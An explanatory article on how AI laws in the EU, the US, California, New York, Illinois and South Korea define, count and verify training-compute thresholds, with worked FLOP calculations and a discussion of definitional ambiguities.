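# Compute thresholds in AI law: how computing is defined, counted and checked

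## What is training compute, and why do AI laws count it?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to produce an AI model. Since 2023, several governments have used it to decide which developers owe special duties, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities or reporting serious incidents. They set a compute threshold, which is a number of operations above which a duty or a legal presumption applies. The threshold is 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros) in the European Union and 10^26 in California. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that gives whoever exceeds a set value more scrutiny than whoever does not.

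Comparing a model's training compute with a legal threshold is easy, but calculating that compute takes skill. Understanding why requires a rough idea of how a company trains a model.

### What the computers do during training

A language model consists mostly of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, often many billions of them. Training is the process of finding good values for them. The developer collects an enormous amount of text and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass, a program combines the text with the parameters, through multiplication and addition, to predict the next token. The program then compares its prediction with the actual next token. In the backward pass, it works back through the model to find how much each parameter contributed to the error. It then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The program repeats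 these steps over trillions of tokens.

Nearly all the work in training is arithmetic, so a single number can express it. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models and estimates their compute. The total is roughly six operations per parameter per token.

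*Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs* works through this calculation for Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. Six times 70 billion is 4.2 × 10^11 operations for each token, which would take one of Google's TPU v5p chips about a millisecond at its full rated speed. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens, for a total of about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. One chip would need about 435 years to do that many. Ten thousand chips would need 16 days if they lost no time, though in practice they always lose some. The number of operations is attractive as a legal measure because it doesn't depend on which chips do the training or how many are used.

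Developers train AI models in stages. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes pre-training, the first stage, as exposing a model to a broad mass of data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then shapes the resulting model. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower data, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer's software rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Running the finished model to answer a question is called inference. Inference also takes computing operations, but the thresholds discussed here count those used in training.

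Pre-training has usually taken far more computing than the other stages of training. *EngGPT2* (2026), a developer's report on its own fairly small language model, lists about 235,000 chip-hours of pre-training and 4,000 of post-training. The chips also ran far less efficiently during post-training, so its share of the operations was even smaller, about 0.6% of a total of 5.7 × 10^22. That ratio may not hold for the leading models of 2026, since Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use.

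### A quantity and a speed

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, meaning one arithmetic step on numbers in the format that AI chips mostly use. FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second, and measures how fast a machine works. A compute threshold depends on the total number of operations, however fast the machine performs them, just as a car warranty that ends at 100,000 kilometres ends there however fast the owner drove.

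Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give an example with the A100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Its rated speed is 312 trillion FLOP/s, so it can perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP at that speed takes about 53,000 chip-weeks, which could be 53,000 chips running for one week or a thousand chips running for about a year.

Professionals confuse the total number of operations with the number per second. In July 2025, the European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a client note by the law firm WilmerHale, defined training compute as the cumulative number of "floating point operations per second (FLOPs)" used to train a model. PYMNTS, a news outlet for the payments industry, made the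 same mistake with the figure 10^24. The Commission's own text correctly uses FLOP for the total and FLOP/second for a chip. Taken literally, a threshold of 10^25 operations per second would cover only a developer with the equivalent of 32 billion A100 chips.

The slip is harmless where the context makes the meaning clear, and it is understandable. Engineers have long written FLOPS for the speed and FLOPs for the plural of the quantity, and *EngGPT2* uses both "TFLOPS" and "TFLOPs" (trillions of each) within a few lines. The word "compute" is also ambiguous, since, as Bengio and colleagues note, people use it for the speed of a processor or for the hardware itself as well. Some rules do concern speed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since revoked, covered computing clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second as well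 as models above 10^26 operations. A cluster exactly at the first limit, running at full speed, would reach the second in under twelve days. A reader who misses "per second" will misread the order by a factor of a million.

### Why regulators picked this measure

Heim and Koessler, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, make the fullest case for counting training compute. Their case depends on the correlation between compute and what a model can do. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and its loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Models with lower loss tend to be better at useful tasks, including dangerous ones. This also makes a compute threshold hard to evade. A developer can lower a model's test scores without reducing its ability, but training with less compute and the same methods produces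 a weaker model. Better methods do reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Heim and Koessler regard this as ordinary progress rather than evasion, which is fair to developers, but a regulator with a fixed threshold still misses models that fall below it as a result.

Training compute can also be estimated before training starts, because a company planning a large run knows the model's design and the amount of data in advance. The run costs millions, so the company has every reason to do the calculation. A law can therefore impose duties that apply during training, such as protecting the parameters from theft. Tests of ability and counts of users come later, since they require a model to test or a product on the market.

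Training compute is also convenient because a law can set one threshold for it instead of separate thresholds for model size and amount of training data. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. The guidelines call it an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but keep it as the most suitable approach at present.

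Finally, a compute threshold affects few developers. Heim and Koessler put the price of 10^25 operations at about $7 million and of 10^26 at about $70 million. They assume a chip rental price that they call optimistic, and they leave out staff and the experiments before the main run, so actual costs are higher. Few organisations can afford them. In mid-2025 Epoch AI's database held more than 3,700 models, but Epoch could identify only 33 public models at or above 10^25 FLOP, from about a dozen developers. A fixed threshold will cover more developers over time, because chips get cheaper and budgets grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) extrapolates to a median of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% range from 103 to 306.

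Heim and Koessler add that outsiders could check the figure. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer used, and for how long, without looking at the model or the data. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the jurisdictions it examined all rely on figures that developers report themselves, and have no independent technical way to verify them.

### A first filter

However, Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute correlates with loss, loss with ability, and ability with risk, but each correlation is loose. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks. Some abilities have appeared in jumps, at least as researchers measured them, while the loss fell smoothly. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as who wants to misuse it and how well hospitals or banks can defend themselves.

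They therefore propose using a threshold as an initial filter, which picks out the models that deserve a closer look and lets the great majority pass. The developer of a model above the threshold should notify the authorities, test the model and assess its risks. The results of that work, rather than the compute, should then generally determine which safeguards the developer must keep. A crude measure should trigger only light, provisional duties, because burdensome and final ones need a better measure. Many problems fall outside the filter entirely. Discrimination in hiring, for example, depends on how an employer uses a system, and copyright infringement can occur at any scale.

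Other fields of regulation also use thresholds this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration, and fully assesses the ecological risk only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires assessments of systemic risk from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, although having fewer users does not make a platform safe.

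The EU's AI rules mostly use the compute threshold as a first filter. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue in the same notification that the model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. *Beyond Training* (September 2026), a paper about governing models in use, finds the present rules inadequate but still calls compute thresholds a useful pre-screen at the training stage. How well the filter works on the newest models is disputed.

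Heim and Koessler acknowledge that direct estimates of risk and tests of what a model can do track danger more closely than compute does, but they prefer compute for the first step because it is much easier to measure. This makes accurate counting matter a good deal. If the filter flags a model that isn't dangerous, the closer review that follows can correct the mistake, but a model below the threshold gets no automatic review. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk, but it has to notice the model first.

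### Two people counting the same run

A threshold works only if two competent people who count the compute of the same training run agree on whether it exceeds the threshold. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that no standard method of counting exists, but they do not think the exact details are critical. The compute of the largest runs has been growing about fourfold each year, which soon outweighs a discrepancy of some tens of per cent.

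The largest training runs are above 10^25 FLOP under any counting convention. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Models closer to the threshold are harder to classify. Besides the 33 models it listed as above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI listed 22 that it believed were below but could not confidently rule out. When developers publish too little, Epoch AI infers compute from test scores, and its own check found that these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

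Two sensible inferences give different figures for the training compute of Inflection-2.5, a language model on the same list. Its developer said that it took 40% of the compute of GPT-4, which comes to 8.4 × 10^24 using Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. That is under the EU threshold. But Inflection-2.5 outperforms its predecessor, Inflection-2, for which the developer had reported 1.0 × 10^25. Epoch AI therefore assumed that the newer model took at least as much compute and entered it at 1.0 × 10^25.

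Epoch AI has to estimate training compute without access to developers' internal records. A developer that has those records can produce a much better figure, but it still has to settle four questions before it can calculate a total. Suppose a company's software reports 4.5 × 10^24 multiply-and-add steps for a model's pre-training.

1. The unit. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* notes that some measuring software treats a multiplication and the addition that goes with it as one operation, because the chip executes them as one instruction. Chip makers usually count two in their speed ratings. The run is 4.5 × 10^24 operations on one convention and 9 × 10^24 on the other.

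2. The method of estimation. The company can calculate from the design of the model and the number of tokens, or from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran. The European Commission accepts any method that the provider judges accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. A report of 9 × 10^24 is then compatible with a true figure anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25.

3. The work included. Heim and Koessler would count pre-training alone. The EU also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training data that a model produces. The US order did not specify how to treat fine-tuning, as *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out. Fine-tuning usually added about 1% to pre-training when Heim and Koessler wrote, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. An extra 14% on 9 × 10^24 gives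 1.03 × 10^25, and the model is over the EU line.

4. The model to which the work belongs. A second company may take the finished parameters and train them further with 10^24 operations of its own. Its own work is a tenth of the EU threshold, while the whole history of the model it sells is above it. Or it may train a new, smaller model on the first one's answers, a technique called distillation. It then acquires some of the ability and none of the parameters, and somebody has to decide whether any of the first model's operations come along.

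## What do the laws say about compute?

Six enacted laws and orders have tied duties for AI developers to a threshold number of computing operations. The first was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump rescinded in January 2025. The other five remain law: the EU's AI Act of 2024; California's SB 53 of 2025; New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026; South Korea's AI Basic Act, whose enforcement decree sets the threshold; and Illinois's SB 315 of July 2026. The European Commission has added a lower threshold in its guidelines on the AI Act. The table is current as of 7 October 2026.

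| Instrument | Number | Unit | Work named as included | Legal effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 3(67) and 51, recital 111 | more than 10^25 | floating-point operations | pre-training, synthetic data generation, fine-tuning and similar work before deployment | presumption of systemic risk, which the provider can rebut | in force; duties apply since 2 August 2025 |
| European Commission guidelines | more than 10^23 | floating-point operations | the Commission's own list, built on recital 111 | a sign that a model is general-purpose, if it also generates language, images or video | in use; not binding |
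| US Order 14110, models | more than 10^26; more than 10^23 for mainly biological sequence data | integer or floating-point operations | none beyond "trained" | duty to report to the government | rescinded 20 January 2025 |
| US Order 14110, clusters | 10^20 per second | integer or floating-point operations per second | not applicable | duty to report to the government | rescinded 20 January 2025 |
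| California SB 53 | more than 10^26 | integer or floating-point operations | original training run, later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications | fixed definition; more duties above $500 million in revenue | in force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | more than 10^26 | integer or floating-point operations | drafted on California's model | fixed definition; more duties above $500 million in revenue | takes effect 1 January 2027 |
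| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26, following California | as in California | drafted on California's model | fixed definition; more duties, including audits, above $500 million in revenue | takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act and decree | at least 10^26 | floating-point operations | "cumulative" computation used for training | one of several conditions, all of which a system must meet | in force since 22 January 2026 |

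### The American order

Much of the later wording comes from the executive order (Federal Register, 2023). Section 4.2 concerned companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. The order defines this as a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performs well, or that somebody could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. The definition does not include a number of operations. Biden instructed the Secretary of Commerce to write technical conditions for such models, and supplied numbers to use in the meantime.

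Any model trained with more than 10^26 integer (whole-number) or floating-point operations met the interim conditions. For models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order did not define "primarily", so it would have been hard to tell which threshold applied to a model trained half on gene sequences and half on scientific papers.

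The order also required companies to report a computing cluster if its machines stood in a single data centre, shared a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed would take about 320,000 A100 chips. A separate rule on foreign customers of American cloud companies had an interim test that covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster of that speed in one data centre. The test would not have covered an even larger training run split between two slower sites.

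A company that exceeded a threshold only had to report to the government; it didn't need permission to continue training. The report had to cover its training plans, its security measures, who held the model's parameters, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The Secretary had not completed the permanent conditions when Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, so the interim thresholds were the only ones that ever applied.

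### Europe's presumption

In the EU, a general-purpose AI model belongs to the class with systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". *Recital 111* on the AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission's official guide to the law, defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The standard therefore rises whenever somebody releases a better model. Under the second paragraph of *Article 51*, also on the Service Desk, a model is presumed to have high impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total.

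The presumption puts the burden of proof on the provider. The Commission doesn't have to show that a model above the threshold is among the most capable. A provider that thinks its model should not be classified as having systemic risk has to show why. Under Article 52, it must give "sufficiently substantiated" arguments in its notification that, because of its specific characteristics, the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk.

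How much a provider can achieve this way is debatable. Its best argument relies on recital 111's comparison with the most advanced models. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3 is 46 times the EU threshold, so the provider of a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could plausibly argue that its model is far from the most advanced. But the word "exceptionally" weakens this argument. If it applied to most models just above the threshold, none of them would be an exception, and the natural remedy would be to change the threshold.

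The Commission can change the thresholds without a new Act of the European Parliament. Under Article 51(3) it "shall adopt delegated acts", a form of secondary legislation, to amend them when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The paragraph mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons, but doesn't specify whether the number should be raised or lowered. There is a reason to lower it, since better algorithms produce the same ability from fewer operations, but also to raise it, since cheaper computing takes more ordinary models past 10^25 while the leading ones move further ahead. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has the original figure.

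That text includes the most recent amendments to the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote many of the Act's other provisions in July 2026. In Article 3, it changes only point 14 and inserts two new points after it, so the definition of a floating-point operation, at point 67, is unchanged. It amends nothing between Articles 50 and 56, so it also does not change the rules on classifying models with systemic risk or the duties of their providers. EUR-Lex, the EU's register of legislation, lists both the Act and the amending regulation as in force.

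The Commission may designate a model below 10^25 on its own initiative, or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider, including the number of parameters, benchmark results, the number of business users, and compute, which the Commission may infer from the cost, duration or energy use of training.

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the AI Act Service Desk's questions and answers, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

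### The lower European number

A provider has to know whether a model is a general-purpose AI model before asking whether it has systemic risk. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but it sets no numerical threshold. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 added an indicative criterion. The model must be trained using more than 10^23 FLOP and be able to generate language (as text or speech) or to generate images or video from text.

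The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP as roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. At six operations per parameter per token, such a model reaches 10^23 after about 17 trillion tokens. That is more than Meta used for the far larger Llama 3, so small models are likely to fall below the threshold. The criterion also has exceptions. The Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech. Although it exceeds the threshold and produces text, it isn't a general-purpose model because it can do only one narrow job. An unusually versatile model below 10^23 can still be general-purpose.

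This number has less legal force than the 10^25 in the Act because the guidelines explain how the Commission reads the law and don't bind the courts. A provider whose model falls between the two numbers has lighter duties, such as keeping technical documentation, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data.

The American order's threshold for biological models was also 10^23, but it was meant to identify models that might help somebody make a pathogen, whereas the European threshold is used to separate general-purpose models from small or specialised ones.

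### Fixed definitions in three American states

California used the order's number for a different kind of rule. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained on a broad data set with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A developer can't exempt a model by showing that it is harmless, and officials can't add a dangerous model trained with fewer operations. This makes the law predictable but rigid. The legislature acknowledged this limitation in a finding, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and may need further legislation.

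The Act's definition of a frontier developer includes anybody who has started to train a model and intends to use enough computing to exceed the threshold. The Act therefore applies to a company planning a run of 2 × 10^26 operations as soon as training starts, even though the run won't pass the threshold until halfway through.

SB 53 then classes a frontier developer as large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents. A large one must also publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. The revenue test spares small companies some paperwork, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. A new laboratory with billions from investors and nothing yet on sale could train the world's largest model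 without counting as a large frontier developer.

The 10^26 threshold can be updated, but California's legislature has to pass any change. Under the Act, the state's Department of Technology makes recommendations each year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether and how to update the definitions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the definitions as due for an annual update, but only the recommendations are annual. The European Commission has a shorter route, because it can amend the EU threshold by delegated act.

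As first signed, New York's RAISE Act defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models, according to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' notes. JD Supra says the Act also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) instead applies the $5 million figure to spending on any single frontier model. Both sources say the 2026 amendment replaced the spending test with one for revenue above $500 million, again counting affiliates.

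The amendment narrowed the upper tier, which no longer includes companies that spend heavily on training but earn little. It also extended some duties to all frontier developers, whatever their revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists these duties, which include a transparency report for each new model. It adds that a company that only hosts somebody else's model, or builds an application on it, isn't a frontier developer. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the state cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their former level. The maximum is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

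The law firms disagree about whether New York's upper tier includes a developer with revenue of exactly $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine includes it, giving the threshold as "$500 million or greater". Cooley and Morrison Foerster say revenue must exceed $500 million, and Morrison Foerster calls the test identical to California's. Their reading is more likely to be correct, because the amendment was meant to bring the two laws into line.

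Illinois followed with SB 315. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as largely tracking the California and New York laws, so the working threshold is again 10^26. The revenue test is also the same. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the bill was signed on 6 July 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's amended law.

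Illinois adds a requirement that large frontier developers hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the Act and assess their internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. If a frontier developer's revenue first passes $500 million during 2028, it qualifies at the start of 2029, because the test is based on the preceding year's revenue, and its audit duty begins on 1 April 2029.

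### South Korea's combined test

The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a note for American exporters, says the Korean Act and its decree both took effect on 22 January 2026. Korean officials considered American practice when they chose the 10^26 threshold, although the American order was no longer in force when the decree took effect.

Accounts of South Korea's rule differ on whether training compute alone is enough to make a system "high-performance AI". Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) says that it is, if the system was trained with at least 10^26 floating-point operations. The system's operator may then have to manage risks over its whole life, protect users and report on how it does so. But ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea’s AI Basic Act* lists the compute figure as one of several criteria that a system has to meet, along with representing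 state-of-the-art technology. The draft decree, as translated in Chambers and Partners' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*, supports ZwillGen's reading, because it requires a system to meet the compute threshold "and" further criteria that the authorities would announce publicly.

On that reading, Korea's threshold works in nearly the opposite way from Europe's. A system below 10^26 operations is exempt from these duties however capable it is, and a system above the threshold may also be exempt. If a company uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train an old-fashioned model with mediocre results, California's law applies, but in Korea the company could argue that its system isn't state of the art. This differs from rebutting the EU presumption, because Korea's further criteria are part of the definition.

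### The same total in different words

These texts all describe a total number of arithmetic steps, but they differ in what the total includes, most clearly in the kind of arithmetic. Article 3(67) of the AI Act and the American order both define a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". The order has a matching definition for integers, but the AI Act has none. Suppose a developer uses 1.2 × 10^25 operations in training and a third of them are on integers. On a literal reading, the EU total is 8 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, while an American count would include all the operations. SB 53 uses the phrase "integer or floating-point operations" without defining either kind, and Korea's decree mentions only floating-point operations.

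SB 53 calls the total a "quantity of computing power", though an engineer would normally take computing power to mean speed. California took the phrase from the executive order, which used it in both senses within a single section. Companies had to report the "total computing power available in each cluster", which is a speed, but the threshold for models was a "quantity of computing power" greater than 10^26 operations, which is a total. The units distinguish the two, because the order adds "per second" only in the tests for clusters. The AI Act's "cumulative amount of computation" and the Korean "cumulative computation" are clearer, but ZwillGen still gives the Korean figure as floating-point operations per second, which is a speed.

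The list of included work also differs. The order had no list, SB 53 lists the original training run and the developer's later changes to the model, and recital 111 also lists the generation of synthetic data. If a company uses 9 × 10^25 operations for training and 2 × 10^25 to generate synthetic data, the European total is 1.1 × 10^26. The work listed in SB 53 totals only 9 × 10^25, so whether this is a frontier model in California depends on whether generating the data is part of training.

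The laws differ in smaller ways too. Korea's threshold includes a total of exactly 10^26, while the American thresholds include only totals above it. No developer can measure a run precisely enough for this to decide a case. Korea's decree also applies its threshold to an AI system, while the other laws apply theirs to a model. A product can combine several models, so the Korean wording leaves some doubt about whether to add their totals together.

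### One model, six laws

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $100 million and no affiliates trains a language model on broad data and offers it in all of these jurisdictions. The training takes 5 × 10^25 operations, all floating-point. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $7 million per 10^25 operations, the computing costs about $35 million.

The model's training compute is 500 times the European Commission's number for a general-purpose model and five times the EU threshold for systemic risk. The model is therefore presumed to pose systemic risk, regardless of the company's modest revenue, and the company must notify the Commission. The company can argue that its model is well behind the leaders, since Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 used about nine times as much compute, but it needs evidence about what the model can do. The heavier duties apply unless the Commission accepts the argument.

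The model doesn't meet the compute threshold anywhere else. Its training used half the operations that California, New York, Illinois and South Korea require, so the three American revenue tests don't come into play, however much the company earns. The executive order wouldn't have covered the model either, unless the training data had been primarily biological sequences, in which case the model would have used 500 times the threshold. The order might still have required the company to report its cluster. A cluster just fast enough to require reporting would finish this training run in about six days at full speed.

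Now suppose the company improves the model with another 6 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. SB 53 counts those operations, so the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26 and the company becomes a frontier developer in California. From January 2027 the same should hold in New York and Illinois. With revenue of $100 million, the company stays in the lower tier in all three states and needs no audit in Illinois. If a corporation with revenue of $1 billion then buys the company, their revenues are combined because they are affiliates, and the company moves into the upper tier even though its compute total hasn't changed. In South Korea the improved model meets the compute condition but would still have to meet the others.

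New York's original law would have given a different result for a distilled model. If the company had made its first version, which took 5 × 10^25 operations, by distilling somebody else's frontier model, the $35 million cost would have exceeded the $5 million test and made it a frontier model. But the company would have spent $65 million too little to count as a large developer, so the Act's main duties would not have applied to it.

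## What counts as one operation?

The totals in that example depend on what counts as a single operation. Article 3 of the EU AI Act counts "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". It describes these numbers, which computers usually use to store fractions, as integers of fixed precision, each scaled by a power of a fixed base. For example, a computer can store 6.25 as the integer 25 and the exponent −2, because 25 × 2^-2 is 6.25.

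### The definition read literally

To carry out the instruction c = a × b + c, a computer multiplies a by b, adds c, and stores the result as the new c. Storing a value is called an assignment. Engineers count the multiplication and the addition as operations but not the assignment, while all three count under the literal wording of the Act.

Counting stored results as operations would make a large difference. Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations on the usual count of six per parameter per token, which is three multiplications and three additions. If the computer also stores one result for each multiplication and addition together, the count rises to nine and the total to 9.45 × 10^24, just below the EU threshold. If it stores the product first and then the sum, the count is twelve and the total is 1.26 × 10^25, above the threshold. Whether the model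 crosses the threshold would then depend on how a chip handles intermediate results, which doesn't affect what the model can do.

Even twelve may be too few, because chips constantly copy numbers between memory and processor and from one chip to another, and each copy is arguably an assignment. The number of copies depends on the size of the memory and how engineers wrote the software, so a literal count would change with both.

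The phrase "mathematical operation" could also cover much larger units of work. A mathematician could call multiplying two matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) a single operation, but a chip needs about 1.1 trillion multiplications and additions to do it if each matrix has 8,192 rows and columns. Nobody proposes counting a training run this way, but only engineering custom rules it out, and the Act doesn't refer to that custom.

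In practice, the European Commission does not count assignments. The factor of six in its formula covers only multiplications and additions, as do the chip speeds used in its other method. A court could still follow the law's literal wording and count assignments, but it seems unlikely that anyone would ask it to. Providers have no reason to argue for a higher count, and the Commission has already published methods that produce the lower one.

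### Multiply and add

Chip makers count a multiply-add, a multiplication followed by an addition, as two operations. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a US rule on exports of advanced chips, describes this as an industry convention for data sheets. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many developers have used for training, performs about 495 trillion multiply-adds per second on 16-bit numbers, so its rated speed is about 989 trillion FLOP/s.

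The Commission's factor of six also counts a multiply-add as two operations; if it counted as one, the factor would be three. The American states have no official formula. A developer in California that had used 1.6 × 10^26 operations on the usual count could report 8 × 10^25 multiply-adds and claim to be below the threshold. That argument is weak, because a multiplication and an addition are two operations in ordinary language. But a developer could also report the lower number by mistake, after copying it from software that counts each multiply-add as one instruction.

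### Integers

The AI Act's definition leaves out integer operations, so on a strict reading, a model trained entirely with integer arithmetic has a total of zero, however large it is.

So far this problem has been theoretical. Jouppi (2017), writing about Google's AI chips, reported that virtually all training at the time used floating-point numbers. Developers switched to integers when they put the finished model to use, rounding its parameters to integers of often just 8 bits, which were usually precise enough for inference. Multiplying 8-bit integers can take a sixth of the energy and chip area of multiplying 16-bit floating-point numbers, so a developer that found a way to train well with integers would have a commercial reason to do it, apart from the law. Recent chips weaken that reason because they also offer 8-bit floating-point arithmetic.

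In a solo article published in April 2024, Heim recommended that the EU write "operations" in its threshold instead of specifying a type of operation. He noted that most training used floating-point numbers but that this could change, and that the broader word would also bring the EU closer to the American executive order. The EU kept "floating-point operations", and South Korea later chose the same term.

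None of the American AI laws uses the word "operations" alone, but their phrase "integer or floating-point operations" has much the same effect, because nearly all arithmetic in training uses one format or the other. A US export rule of January 2025 came closer to using the word alone. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's note *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the rule covered the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10^26 "computation operations", without specifying a number type.

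Including integer operations also creates a problem, because chips use integer arithmetic for housekeeping, such as working out where in memory a number is stored or how many times a loop has run. Read literally, "integer operations" covers all of this, but neither of the Commission's methods nor any common engineering formula includes it. A law could avoid both problems by counting only arithmetic on the model's parameters and data, in whatever format the computer stores them.

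### Precision and speed

Precision is the number of bits, or binary digits, that a computer uses to store one number. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 different values, eight allow 256, and four allow 16. Developers accept the coarser rounding of smaller formats because chips calculate faster with fewer bits. The AI Act's definition sets no minimum number of bits, so operations on 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point numbers count too.

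Lower precision barely changes the number of operations needed to train a given model on given data. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations at either 16 or 8 bits, because the computer performs the same multiplications and additions on less precise numbers at 8 bits. The developer may add steps to rescale numbers too large or too small for the 8-bit format, but these add few operations.

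Using fewer bits reduces the time the operations take. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion FLOP/s at 8 bits, twice its speed at 16 bits. Suppose a developer runs 5,000 of these chips for 40 days at 40% of their maximum speed. At 16 bits, the chips perform 6.8 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold. At 8 bits and the same 40%, they perform 1.4 × 10^25, which is above it. The 8-bit total is higher because the developer can put twice as many tokens through the model in the same 40 days.

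Chip-hours alone are therefore not enough to calculate training compute. A cloud company that knows how many H100s a customer rented, and how busy they were, also needs to know the numerical precision used to estimate the compute within a factor of two.

The Commission tells providers to count all operations equally, whatever their floating-point precision. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute recommends the same and extends it to integer operations. The Forum is an association of large AI developers, but this advice doesn't favour its members, because discounting 8-bit operations would give them lower totals. The Forum argues that the total number of operations is the main driver of a model's capabilities, although it acknowledges that the workload behind an operation may differ with precision.

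### How export controls count

US export controls treat precision differently. They regulate hardware speed, and officials have changed their minds more than once about which operations matter.

For more than a decade, the government rated computers by a formula that included operations on short numbers. By the early 2000s, cheap ordinary processors could do many of these operations, mostly for sound and video. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explained that counting them overstated the scientific ability of computers with such processors by up to a factor of two. The Bureau adopted a new formula that counted only double-precision (normally 64-bit) floating-point operations. The new formula also gave more weight to vector processors, a specialised design that the Bureau considered more important for national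 security. Officials had considered simpler measures, including a count of processors, but found that every alternative raised problems of definition or needed more confidential data from manufacturers.

The 2006 formula made sense for scientific computers, but it would be useless for AI training because a model trained entirely at 16 bits would score zero.

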